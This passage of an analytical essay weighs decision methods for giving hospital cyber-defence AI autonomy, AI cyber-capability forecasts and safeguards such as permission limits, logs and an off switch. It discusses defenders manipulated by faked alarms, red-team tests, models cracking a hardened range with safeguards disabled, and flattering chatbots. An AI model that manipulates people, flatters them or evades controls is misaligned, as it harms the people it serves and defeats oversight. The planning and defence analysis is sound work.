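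Next, a computer model calculates the result of each policy in many futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with using a model to describe one best-estimate future. The planners then look for a policy with small regret across many futures and measures. When results are gains, they may divide regret by the best available result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best policy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

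The planners then have the computer search for futures in which the promising policy fails. Suppose bounded autonomy has a regret of 20 or less in 9,400 of 10,000 futures, and wards have borrowed many office laptops in nearly all of the other 600. The managers could remove borrowed laptops from the list of machines that the software may disconnect, and run the model again. The 94 percent success rate is not the probability that the policy will succeed, because it depends on how the planners chose the 10,000 futures.

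Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. Planners can examine any future that turns out to affect the choice and remove it if it proves implausible. This advice would be risky with a strict minimax rule, because a single impossible future could determine which policy is chosen.

When the researchers tested the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, none of the fixed strategies was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as events unfold. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes a later application in which seven American states looked for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable. The resulting strategies combined early decisions with guidance on how to change them later.

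Abbass and colleagues propose a related procedure for deciding how many vehicles an army needs. A program finds good fleets for each scenario, then tests every fleet in all the scenarios and adds up the cost of the tasks that fleet cannot complete. It also groups similar fleets, so planners can see which purchases would lead from the current fleet to several future ones.

Robust decision making suits problems with many uncertainties, a usable computer model and enough time to revise the policies. A single hospital probably could not afford it for one piece of software, but a national health service could do the analysis once for all its hospitals. The model also has to include the mechanism that causes the trouble, because running it more times will not show that borrowed laptops matter if it has no variable for them.

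### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed a method that starts with a best estimate instead of a list of futures. Planners state the minimum result they need and ask how wrong the estimate could be before a policy fails to deliver it:

**robustness = largest error in the estimate at which the policy still meets the requirement**

Suppose the managers estimate that an intruder needs 180 minutes to get from a stolen password to encrypted records. The engineer needs 30 minutes to respond, so human approval still works if the estimate is up to 150 minutes too high. Under bounded autonomy, the software disconnects an office laptop in 2 minutes, which leaves room for an error of up to 178 minutes. If criminals with rented AI tools need less than ten minutes, as in one scenario, the estimate would be more than 170 minutes too high, and only the software could respond in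 time. On clinical machines, the software has to ask first, so bounded autonomy would be no faster than human approval.

A stricter requirement reduces robustness. If the managers wanted to stop every intruder with an hour to spare, human approval would meet that requirement only if the error were no more than 90 minutes.

Ben-Haim also considers favourable surprises. Lempert and colleagues note that this can help people, such as entrepreneurs, who would risk a lot for a rare chance of a large gain. The hospital's managers could ask how wrong their estimate would have to be for them to do without a night engineer. If intruders needed at least eight hours, the day shift could deal with most of them, but that would mean the estimate was five hours too low.

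Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, has objected that info-gap theory searches outwards from an estimate that may be little more than a guess. A policy can tolerate large errors in an estimate of 180 minutes and still do badly in a different situation, such as when the intruder takes over the defensive software. The objection is strong when uncertainty is deep, so the theory suits problems where planners have a reasonable estimate but do not know how far to trust it, such as the load on a bridge.

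### What probabilities add

Suppose the managers become certain that attackers are fast but still do not know whether the defender is manipulable. If *p* is the probability that it is, the expected losses are:

**full autonomy: 20 × (1 − p) + 120 × p = 20 + 100p**

**bounded autonomy: 40 × (1 − p) + 70 × p = 40 + 30p**

Full autonomy has the smaller expected loss when *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Minimax regret does not use *p*, so it leads to bounded autonomy whether *p* is 1 percent or 90 percent. At 1 percent, bounded autonomy would raise the hospital's expected loss by about 19 points compared with full autonomy.

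If attackers are certain to be slow, full autonomy is best when *p* is below 1/12, bounded autonomy when it is between 1/12 and 1/3, and human approval when it is above 1/3. If the defender is probably manipulable, human approval is therefore best when attacks are slow, but bounded autonomy is best when they are fast.

Probabilities also help the managers decide how much to spend on testing the defender. With fast attackers and *p* at 2/7, both forms of autonomy have an expected loss of about 49 points. If the managers could learn whether the defender was manipulable, they would choose full autonomy for a sound defender and bounded autonomy for a manipulable one, and the expected loss would fall to about 34. A perfect test would therefore be worth about 14 points, and a real test would be worth somewhat less because it can be wrong.

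### Can planners really avoid probabilities?

Bayesians hold that a rational person attaches a probability to every uncertain event and revises it as evidence arrives. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* credits Savage with making this view compelling. He argued that people should act as though their beliefs were personal probabilities. This argument is an important source of the case against minimax regret, a rule that Savage himself set out.

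In the Bayesian view, planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them when they decide which futures to include. Suppose a hospital manager proposes a fifth future, in which a faulty update makes the software treat ordinary traffic as an attack. With human approval, the engineer refuses the disconnections and the loss is 10 points. Bounded autonomy loses 95 points, because wards have borrowed many of the laptops that the software disconnects, and full autonomy loses 150.

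The largest regrets are now 80 for human approval, 85 for bounded autonomy and 140 for full autonomy, so the managers would switch to human approval. The rule gives the same result whether a faulty update is likely this year or extremely unlikely. To decide whether to include the fifth future in the table, the managers still have to judge whether it is probable enough to matter.

Proponents of robust methods reply that a precise number can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. Suppose three experts put the probability that the defender is manipulable at 10, 25 and 50 percent. Their average is about 28.3 percent, just below 2/7, so with fast attackers full autonomy would have the smaller expected loss, by less than 0.2 points. A report that gave only the average would recommend full autonomy without showing how much the experts disagree. If the third expert is right, full autonomy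 has an expected loss of 70 points, compared with 55 for bounded autonomy.

Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in problems such as climate change. Abbass and colleagues argue that probabilities require a great deal of data, that past trends are a poor guide beyond the short term, and that no probability distribution based on them covers real shocks. The Government Office for Science says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. Probabilities for such scenarios would not have to add up to 100 percent, and their meaning would be unclear. The hospital's four futures don't overlap in this way, but the hospital could still move from one to another within a year.

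The Bayesians are right that a choice of policy implies something about probabilities. If attackers are fast, managers who want the smallest expected loss and choose bounded autonomy are acting as though *p* were at least 2/7. To check this choice, they only need to judge whether *p* is above or below 2/7. Lempert and colleagues similarly recommend asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If all the experts' estimates are on the same side of the threshold, their disagreement does not affect the choice. Here the estimates of 10, 25 and 50 percent fall on both sides, so the managers have good reason to pay for a test.

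Savage himself accepted some of the case for robust methods. He imagined telling a critic that he did not know his own mind well enough to rely on his probabilities, but did know the most he could lose under the minimax rule. He regarded minimax as a rule of thumb for such cases.

### When an extra option changes the choice

Another weakness of regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others, because regret compares each policy with the best one available. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two backup services for its records.

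| Option | Loss in a quiet year | Loss in a year with an attack | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic backup | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Premium backup | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| No backup | 10 | 100 | – | 70 |

With two options, the managers choose the premium service. Then the finance director asks them to consider having no backup. This is the cheapest option in a quiet year, so the premium service's largest regret doubles to 40. The managers reject the new option but switch to the basic service.

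Savage attributes this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares choosing this way to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". He does not think the objection rules out regret as a rule of thumb, but it means that somebody could steer a decision by adding an option that has no chance of winning. A fixed limit on losses avoids this problem, because adding a policy does not change the losses of the others.

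The hospital's choice of bounded autonomy is safe from this effect as long as no new policy has a negative loss. Human approval will always have a regret of at least 80, while bounded autonomy never loses more than 70 points, so its regret cannot exceed 70. Full autonomy will always have a regret of at least 65. It beats bounded autonomy only when the defender is sound, and in that case bounded autonomy never loses more than 40 points. A new policy could be better than all three, but it could not make human approval or full autonomy a better choice than bounded autonomy.

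### Plans that can change

The loss table compares the policies as if the managers could not change their choice later. But the hospital can revise its policy, so the managers also need to know when to change it. Robust decision making often leads to strategies that change as new information arrives, and two other methods also help with this.

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with an organisation's existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and pick out those that could become false during the plan's lifetime and would make it fail if they did. For each one, they choose signposts that would warn them it is failing, shaping actions that make it more likely to hold, and hedging actions that limit the damage if it fails. Lempert and colleagues report that the method helped the US Army make its plans less vulnerable.

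Bounded autonomy assumes that no patient depends on an office laptop, which stops being true when a ward borrows one. The signpost could be a count of the office laptops that open patient records from a ward. The managers could shape the future by giving each ward a spare laptop that the software is not allowed to disconnect, and hedge by keeping paper forms at the nurses' station. The method needs no computer model or loss table, so it suits an organisation that has a plan but little time for analysis. It is less useful for choosing between several plans.

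Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed adaptive pathways for Dutch water management, where it is unclear how fast the sea will rise. They first work out the conditions under which each policy stops meeting its objectives. A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by a certain amount, whether that takes 30 years or 80. They then identify the policies that could take over at that point and draw the possible sequences much like a metro map. Planners choose a sequence, monitor the conditions and prepare to switch policies before the current one stops meeting its objectives.

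At the hospital, the time an intruder needs plays the role of sea level. Human approval stops working when that time falls below the engineer's 30 minutes, which could happen next year or never. Adaptive pathways suit problems in which conditions change slowly enough to measure and the next policy takes a long time to prepare. They are less suitable for sudden changes, such as the release of an attack tool that cuts the intruder's time from hours to minutes overnight.

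### An adaptive plan for the hospital

The managers can now turn their choice of bounded autonomy into a plan that they can adapt.

| Part of the plan | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| First step | Let the software disconnect office laptops alone, but make it ask before it touches clinical machines |
| Signpost | Track the median time from an intruder's entry to the first encrypted file in reported attacks on hospitals |
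| Trigger | Start preparing the next step when the median falls below 130 minutes |
| Prepared next step | Have two outside teams try to fool the software, and adopt full autonomy only if it passes both tests and the median falls below 30 minutes |

The trigger has to come well before the 30-minute mark because preparation takes time. Suppose the managers need six months to run the tests and train the staff. News of attacks also arrives late. In Manifold Security's list of incidents involving AI agents, the median delay before public disclosure was 70 days. Criminal attacks on hospitals may follow a different pattern, but if the delay is similar, the managers need about 8.3 months of warning. If the time that intruders need falls by half every four months, the trigger should be:

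**30 minutes × 2^(8.3 ÷ 4) ≈ 126 minutes**

If the time halves only once a year, a trigger of about 48 minutes is enough. A 130-minute trigger is therefore cautious, and a false alarm would result in two tests that the hospital did not yet need.

The managers can also calculate whether the tests justify more authority. Suppose a sound defender passes a test 90 percent of the time and a manipulable one passes 20 percent of the time. With fast attackers, these are the expected losses:

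| Rule for adopting full autonomy | Sound defender | Manipulable defender | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| After one passed test | 22 | 80 | 10 |
| After two passed tests | 23.8 | 72 | 3.8 |

One test halves the largest expected regret, but the expected loss with a manipulable defender rises to 80, above the hospital's limit of 75. With two tests, both figures are acceptable, though there is still a 4 percent chance that a manipulable defender passes both, in which case the hospital would lose 120 points. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The two teams should therefore use different methods, because the second test would add nothing if both missed the same trick.

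The tests also help people with different beliefs agree. Savage imagines two people, Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on the result of a vote. Peter is certain that 55 percent of voters supported the proposal, and Paul is certain that 55 percent opposed it. They can look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots first, so they agree to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each thinks the sample has only about a 0.08 percent chance of misleading them.

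The hospital's managers could similarly agree on the tests without agreeing on *p*. If the defender passes two tests, a manager who had thought it 70 percent likely to be manipulable should lower that estimate to about 10 percent, which is below 2/7. The estimate would stay above 2/7 only if it had started at 89 percent or higher.

Savage adds that once Peter and Paul have seen the ballots, one of them will probably want to break the agreement. The managers should therefore write down, before the tests begin, what counts as a pass and what they will do if the software fails. If it fails and attackers are fast, the hospital should keep bounded autonomy, which has the smallest loss in that future. If it fails while attacks are still slow, the hospital should return to human approval and pay for an engineer to stay on site at night.

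## How scenarios have fared against events and forecasts

The hospital's plan depends on four scenarios and a guess about how quickly attackers are speeding up. The years described in some older cybersecurity scenarios have now arrived, so the managers can compare those scenarios with what happened. They can also compare their guess with measurements of AI's hacking ability, which rose so fast in 2026 that a March forecast needed correcting within months.

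### Berkeley's scenarios reach 2025

Four Berkeley scenarios from 2018, including "Trust Us", describe the world of 2025. *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) compared them with what happened. The last column below gives a stricter verdict, based on whether any event could have proved the claim wrong and what people already knew in 2018.

| Development by 2025 | Verdict of Merrill and Weber | Stricter verdict |
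|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum computing advanced in sudden jumps | Right | Too vague to count |
| Governments treated AI and chips as national assets | Right | Partly right |
| Governments and technology companies grew closer | Underestimated | Fair |
| Fake audio and video made identity harder to prove | Underestimated | Fair |
| Researchers who changed jobs spread knowledge | Missed | Fair |
| Criminals began renting out ransomware | Missed | Fair |
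| Attackers got in through suppliers | Could not have been seen | Missed |

The claim about sudden jumps has no date, size or named product, so almost any surprising invention would have confirmed it. Generative AI did arrive abruptly after 2022, but Merrill and Weber's example for quantum computing is that NIST brought forward its timetable for replacing vulnerable encryption, which is a precaution rather than a breakthrough.

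The claim about national assets deserves more credit. In "Quantum Leap", another of the four scenarios, governments try to stop quantum computers from spreading and fail. Governments later restricted exports of a different strategic technology, advanced chips. The scenario's general pattern would therefore have prepared a planner well, although its details would have led them to focus on the wrong technology.

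For a hospital, the most serious omission from the scenarios is ransomware, which grew because of a new business model in which developers rent their malware to other criminals. Merrill and Weber call overlooking it "ironic and unacceptable" and admit that they concentrated on technology and gave too little attention to how criminals organise and earn money. The WannaCry ransomware had disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, which was a clear warning sign.

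They should have counted attacks through suppliers as a miss, but they list them with the pandemic among the things they could not have foreseen. Their example is SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in a trusted company's software update, but NotPetya had already spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. They also failed to foresee how much knowledge researchers would carry from one AI company to another, which can give away a developer's research secrets without any theft.

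Merrill and Weber graded their own work and chose the categories afterwards, so their admissions of failure are more credible than their claims of success. If four scenarios contained ten claims each, and each claim had a one-in-five chance of coming true by luck, about eight of the 40 would come true, enough for a favourable review. Scenario writers could guard against this by writing a few checkable statements at the start, such as "The United States will restrict exports of advanced AI chips before 2026", and asking outsiders to score them.

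An outsider might credit the scenarios with one more success than Merrill and Weber do. In "Trust Us", people distrust an AI that can explain its own decisions and "knows exactly what they want to hear", according to the slides in NSI's *Cybersecurity Futures Workshop* (2019). Few people in 2018 had used such an AI, and chatbots that flatter their users have since become a familiar problem. This detail is also more specific than either of the two successes Merrill and Weber claim.

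### Predictions that many experts shared

A wider group of forecasters did not do much better. In *Future Scenarios and Challenges for Security and Privacy*, Williams, Axon and colleagues (2018) collected 30 predictions from companies, universities and international organisations, and merged similar ones into ten themes. Their sources included an earlier set of Berkeley scenarios, so the check is not fully independent.

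Several of the themes have held up. Some countries do shelter cybercriminals by refusing to prosecute them, and companies do buy insurance against attacks. The most specific prediction was that attack tools built by governments would leak and criminals would reuse them. This happened in 2017, when WannaCry used a leaked tool developed by American intelligence. The available version of the survey dates from July 2018, but the researchers probably presented an earlier one at a conference in 2016. The prediction showed foresight only if it was already in that earlier version, since the 2018 version came out after WannaCry.

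Ransomware appears in none of the ten themes, and machine learning appears only as a way to influence consumers and voters, not to attack or defend a network. The method makes such gaps likely, because Williams and colleagues chose their sources partly by how often other researchers had cited them and kept the themes they found most representative. An odd prediction that only one person made was unlikely to be included. The hospital's managers are trying to avoid surprises, so they could keep a separate list of such predictions.

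### What the British government had to change

When the Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios, it kept most of the factors but changed the range of some. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest level of adoption it considers plausible for 2030 now involves widespread use.

Other changes had little to do with events. In its scenario of mass job losses, the office raised adoption from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs, which was equally true in 2023. It also lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 in the scenario that became "Take-Off", although the original story was already about AI that pursues the wrong goals. Both corrections suggest that reviewers overlooked contradictions in the first set.

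A revision by the same office is a weaker test than a comparison with events in 2030, but it still suggests that a list of factors stays useful longer than assumptions about pace. The hospital can probably keep attacker speed as a factor for many years, but it should expect to update its estimate of that speed often.

### What detailed stories do to judgement

Scenarios can also mislead people who never treat them as predictions. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in 1982. One group's typical estimate of the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14 percent. The other group's typical estimate of the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations was 0.47 percent. The two events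 together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension.

The experiment could also be read in favour of scenarios. Each forecaster answered only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. The first group may have given too low an estimate because they forgot about Poland, in which case the story reminded the second group of a real danger. Scenarios may therefore help people notice a cause but still lead them to overestimate the probability of the whole story.

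The hospital's scenario about faked alarms shows how quickly details reduce a probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that criminals attack the hospital with AI tools, a 50 percent chance that they then learn what triggers the software, a 60 percent chance that they go on to fake those signs, and a 40 percent chance that this closes a ward:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 percent**

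Each added step makes the story easier to picture and less likely to happen in full.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tried to put this weakness to use. People who give a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. In Schoemaker's experiments, business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, as long as the scenarios were believable. He argued that one bias was offsetting another, because vivid stories made extreme outcomes feel possible to overconfident people. For example, a hospital manager might first estimate that an intruder needs between one and four hours to encrypt the records, and afterwards say between ten minutes and two days. The second range, unlike the first, includes attacks that end before the engineer can log in, but it is an improvement only if the first range was too narrow.

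In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that working through detailed scenarios led experts to overestimate probabilities. He asked specialists to judge possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, and to break those futures down into more detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates more than experts devoted to one big theory, because they could imagine more of the scenarios coming true.

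The hospital's managers could make the same mistake if they discussed their four futures one at a time and gave them probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 45 percent, which add up to 150. Even a small overestimate could change their decision. An afternoon spent on faked alarms could lead a manager to raise the probability that the software is manipulable from 25 to 35 percent, without any new evidence about the software. If attackers are fast, that would cross the 29 percent threshold and change the choice from full to bounded autonomy. The managers should therefore write down their probabilities before the discussion, and afterwards revise all four together so that they add up to 100.

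### Do scenarios lead to better decisions?

Scenario planners, like the organisers of exercises, reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Merrill and Weber write that scenarios cannot precisely predict the future but bring out decisions people can take now. The Government Office for Science likewise wants scenarios to expose blind spots and challenge assumptions. The reply is reasonable, since a fire drill can be useful even if there is never a fire, but it means that planners need evidence of how scenarios affect decisions.

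Some of that evidence comes from *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), which studied framing, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same result is described as a gain or a loss. For instance, people may accept a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients but reject one that lets 400 of them die. In the experiment, management students who went through a full scenario process were less prone to framing and made decisions that scored better than those of students who used conventional planning tools. However, the students were working on an exercise, so their decisions had no real consequences.

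*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) found that transport planners tended to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had just used. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options. But they did not consistently become less confident, so Schoemaker's result with students may not apply to experts. Flexibility is often sensible under deep uncertainty, although it costs money that may never be recovered.

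The British office reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find them helpful, but not that policies turned out better. Shell's experience is more encouraging, but it is a single case with no comparison group. There is reasonable evidence that scenarios change how people think, but very little that organisations fare better as a result.

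A health service could test this at modest cost. It could choose 40 hospitals, randomly assign 20 to a scenario exercise, and have the other 20 spend the same time on an ordinary risk review. A year later, it could hold the same surprise drill in all 40 and measure how long each takes to restore its wards.

### Correcting a scenario with a forecast

The 2026 scenario about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents explains how they might spread, but its starting date depends on a rough forecast that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. The forecast is based on a calculation of when AI would be able to complete 192-hour tasks, roughly a month of full-time work, half the time.

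For software engineering, they started from 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025 and assumed that the length doubles every seven months, which gives a date of late 2028. For cyberattacks, they started from 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and used a doubling time of eight months from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives spring 2030. They called their result a rough sketch because it assumes that past trends continue and that test tasks resemble real operations.

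The calculation follows a simple formula:

**t = d × log₂(H₁ ÷ H₀)**

Here *t* is the time until AI can complete tasks of length *H₁*, *H₀* is the length it can complete now, and *d* is the doubling time. Going from 1 hour to 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, takes about 7.3 doublings. These start and end points are illustrative, but they show how much *t* depends on *d*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had internally reduced its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, separately tested models on tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

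| Estimate | Months per doubling | Months from 1-hour to 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 | 72 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 59 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 42 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 34 |

With AISI's later figure, the scenario's date for cyber tasks moves from spring 2030 to spring 2028. The rest of the scenario can stay the same, but defenders have two fewer years to prepare.

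Other choices affect the estimates almost as much. If AI could already complete 2-hour tasks, the wait would be one doubling shorter. If an agent needed to handle six months of work instead of one month, the wait would be about 21 months longer at the slower rate and 12 months longer at the faster one. Reliability also matters, because an intruder may get only one chance at some steps. The AI model behind the software estimate could complete tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes half the time, but for an 80 percent success rate the figure fell to 55 minutes. Starting the estimate from 55 minutes would move the software date from late 2028 to mid-2030.

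Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its test had also become too easy. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap on how much text each model could process, which AISI uses to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a limit.

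### A test that fell on first use

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, where an attack takes many steps. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

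AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger protection than the weakly defended earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. The models started from a computer on the network without a company account and had to obtain the research administrator's scrambled password. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had obtained it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

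Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. The median is the better figure for planning.

The models' methods may matter more than the time they took. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Scenarios in which AI attackers only repeat known techniques faster are therefore already out of date.

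### Why a test range is not a hospital

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. A security team might have noticed the models' experiments and stopped them. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and left out security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

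Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress changes the risks for all organisations.

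Some differences make the test harder than real life. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and a hospital with an unpatched scanner is probably one of them. AISI regards its results as a minimum because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. But a hospital also has cloud services, old equipment and thousands of users that the small simulated network lacked, and these could either confuse an AI attacker or give it more ways in.

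Attackers also don't need the perfect record that the models achieved in the test. Suppose the hospital's staff and defences stopped 19 of 20 attempts, and each attempt cost the same $168:

**cost per successful break-in = $168 ÷ 0.05 = $3,360**

Many criminals could afford that. The calculation holds only if failed attempts don't lead to an arrest or alert the next victim, so a hospital that reports failed attempts quickly makes a successful attack more expensive for everyone who attacks hospitals.

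### Experts have been too slow

The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model passed it the first time AISI used it. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model was originally expected to pass until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. The people who set the test underestimated the models despite being better informed than almost anyone.

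Expert panels have made similar mistakes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a probability of 8.6 percent should happen about once in twelve cases, but both groups also underestimated AI on other tests in the same tournament. ENISA's panel ranked AI-enhanced attacks low among the threats for 2030. It could still be right, although the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 make its ranking look doubtful.

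A planner should not assume that every forecast is too slow. Extrapolating recent trends would miss a slowdown like the one in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. An expert panel is most useful when its members name the evidence that would change their minds, because the hospital can then look for that evidence.

### Which measures would make good signposts

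A good signpost gives the hospital enough warning to act, is relevant to the decision, and has room to rise or fall. Ideally, someone independent of the software vendor also measures it regularly. Few of the available figures meet all these conditions.

| Possible signpost | Latest position | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Rising faster than AISI's trends | Low, until the tests include longer tasks |
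| Success on a hardened range without defenders | Two models have succeeded | Low, because models have already passed it |
| Success on a range with active defenders | AISI plans to add such defences | High, because hospitals have defenders too |
| Time for open models to catch up | 4 to 7 months | High, because criminals can download these models |
| Time from entry to encryption in real attacks | Varies between attacks and is slow to emerge | High for the decision, but a late warning |

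The hospital's adaptive plan uses the time from entry to encryption as its measure, and the managers should keep it. By the time it changes, however, other hospitals have already been attacked. Security companies also publish how long intruders take to get from the first computer to the next, and CrowdStrike's 2025 report put the average at 48 minutes. That figure is available sooner, but it covers all kinds of organisations and only one step of an attack.

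The time open models take to match closed ones gives an earlier warning. AISI found that on short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, the June 2026 open model that Hugging Face's engineers used, matched a closed model from February 2026. On cyber ranges, it matched one from November 2025. That is a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from 2025.

The hospital managers' preparations take six months. If they start on the day a closed model first beats a range with active defenders, and open models do the same seven months later, the hospital will be ready with a month to spare. If open models take only four months, criminals will have the same ability two months before the hospital is ready.

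## The rules and safeguards that the scenarios support

The hospital's plan lets its software disconnect office laptops on its own. The managers still have to define that permission exactly, record how the software uses it and decide who pays for mistakes. Some safeguards are outside their control, since only AI developers can protect their models' weights and only governments can force companies to report incidents. Each measure takes time or money, so it matters whether it would be useful even if its scenario never happened.

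### Limits on what the software may do

A self-driving car may drive itself only in certain conditions, such as on motorways in good weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to autonomous cyber defence. They define a defender's limits as a set of permitted combinations:

**permitted combinations ⊆ machines × times × data × actions**

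The symbol ⊆ means that the permitted combinations are some or all of the possible ones. Suppose the hospital distinguishes three kinds of machine (office laptops, servers and clinical machines), two times (normal running and maintenance), two kinds of data (ordinary files and patient records) and four actions (raising an alert, slowing a connection, disconnecting a machine and cancelling passwords). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 combinations. The managers permit alerts in all 12 situations. They also let the software slow or disconnect office laptops without patient records during normal running, which makes 14 permitted combinations. If a ward borrows a laptop and opens patient records on it, the software then needs permission to slow or disconnect it.

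The limits on the defence software can widen in an emergency. For example, it could temporarily isolate a machine it must normally leave alone if there are strong signs of ransomware and the software has recently passed an integrity check. This exception helps against fast attackers but weakens the protection against faked alarms. An intruder who imitated a severe infection could trigger the exception, and the software would still pass the integrity check because nobody had altered it.

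Faked alarms are the main reason for such limits, but the limits also contain the damage from faulty updates and ordinary false alarms. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) recommends assuming that an AI model will misbehave and restricting the harm it can do. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise advises giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires.

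The limits slow defence and add administration, since somebody has to update them whenever the hospital moves a machine or plans maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts. Participants complained that compliance duties and demands for explanations already slow the adoption of defensive AI in regulated sectors.

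### Reversible actions, logs and an off switch

Kang and colleagues sort defensive software into three tiers by the consequences of its actions. Software in the lowest tier only gives advice. In the middle tier, it may take actions that staff can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one computer. The top tier covers actions such as cancelling passwords across an organisation. The hospital's permission for its software to disconnect laptops belongs in the middle tier, which requires risk assessments, logs and rehearsed recovery.

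Every reversible action needs a rehearsed way to undo it. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority until a later rehearsal succeeds. This is a good rule because the hospital can test it without knowing what future attackers will do. But rehearsals take staff time, and reconnecting a bedside monitor doesn't undo the harm if a patient's heart stopped while it was offline.

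Logs should be in a store the software cannot rewrite, ideally one that receives data over a one-way connection. They record the alerts, the software's version, its commands and any human intervention. The default test in *SecODD* requires at least 95 percent of the necessary records to be available after an incident. If the hospital needs 200 records, it can pass with ten missing, even if those ten cover the minute when the software disconnected a ward. The managers should therefore name a few records that must never be missing. Logs also cost money to store and may contain patient data that intruders want.

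An off switch is the main protection in the scenario where a faulty update disconnects monitors across a region. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to stop the software, so that it can still be stopped if one connection fails. But an intruder who reached the switch could use it to remove the hospital's defences, so the switch needs its own access controls and logs.

### Approval by people

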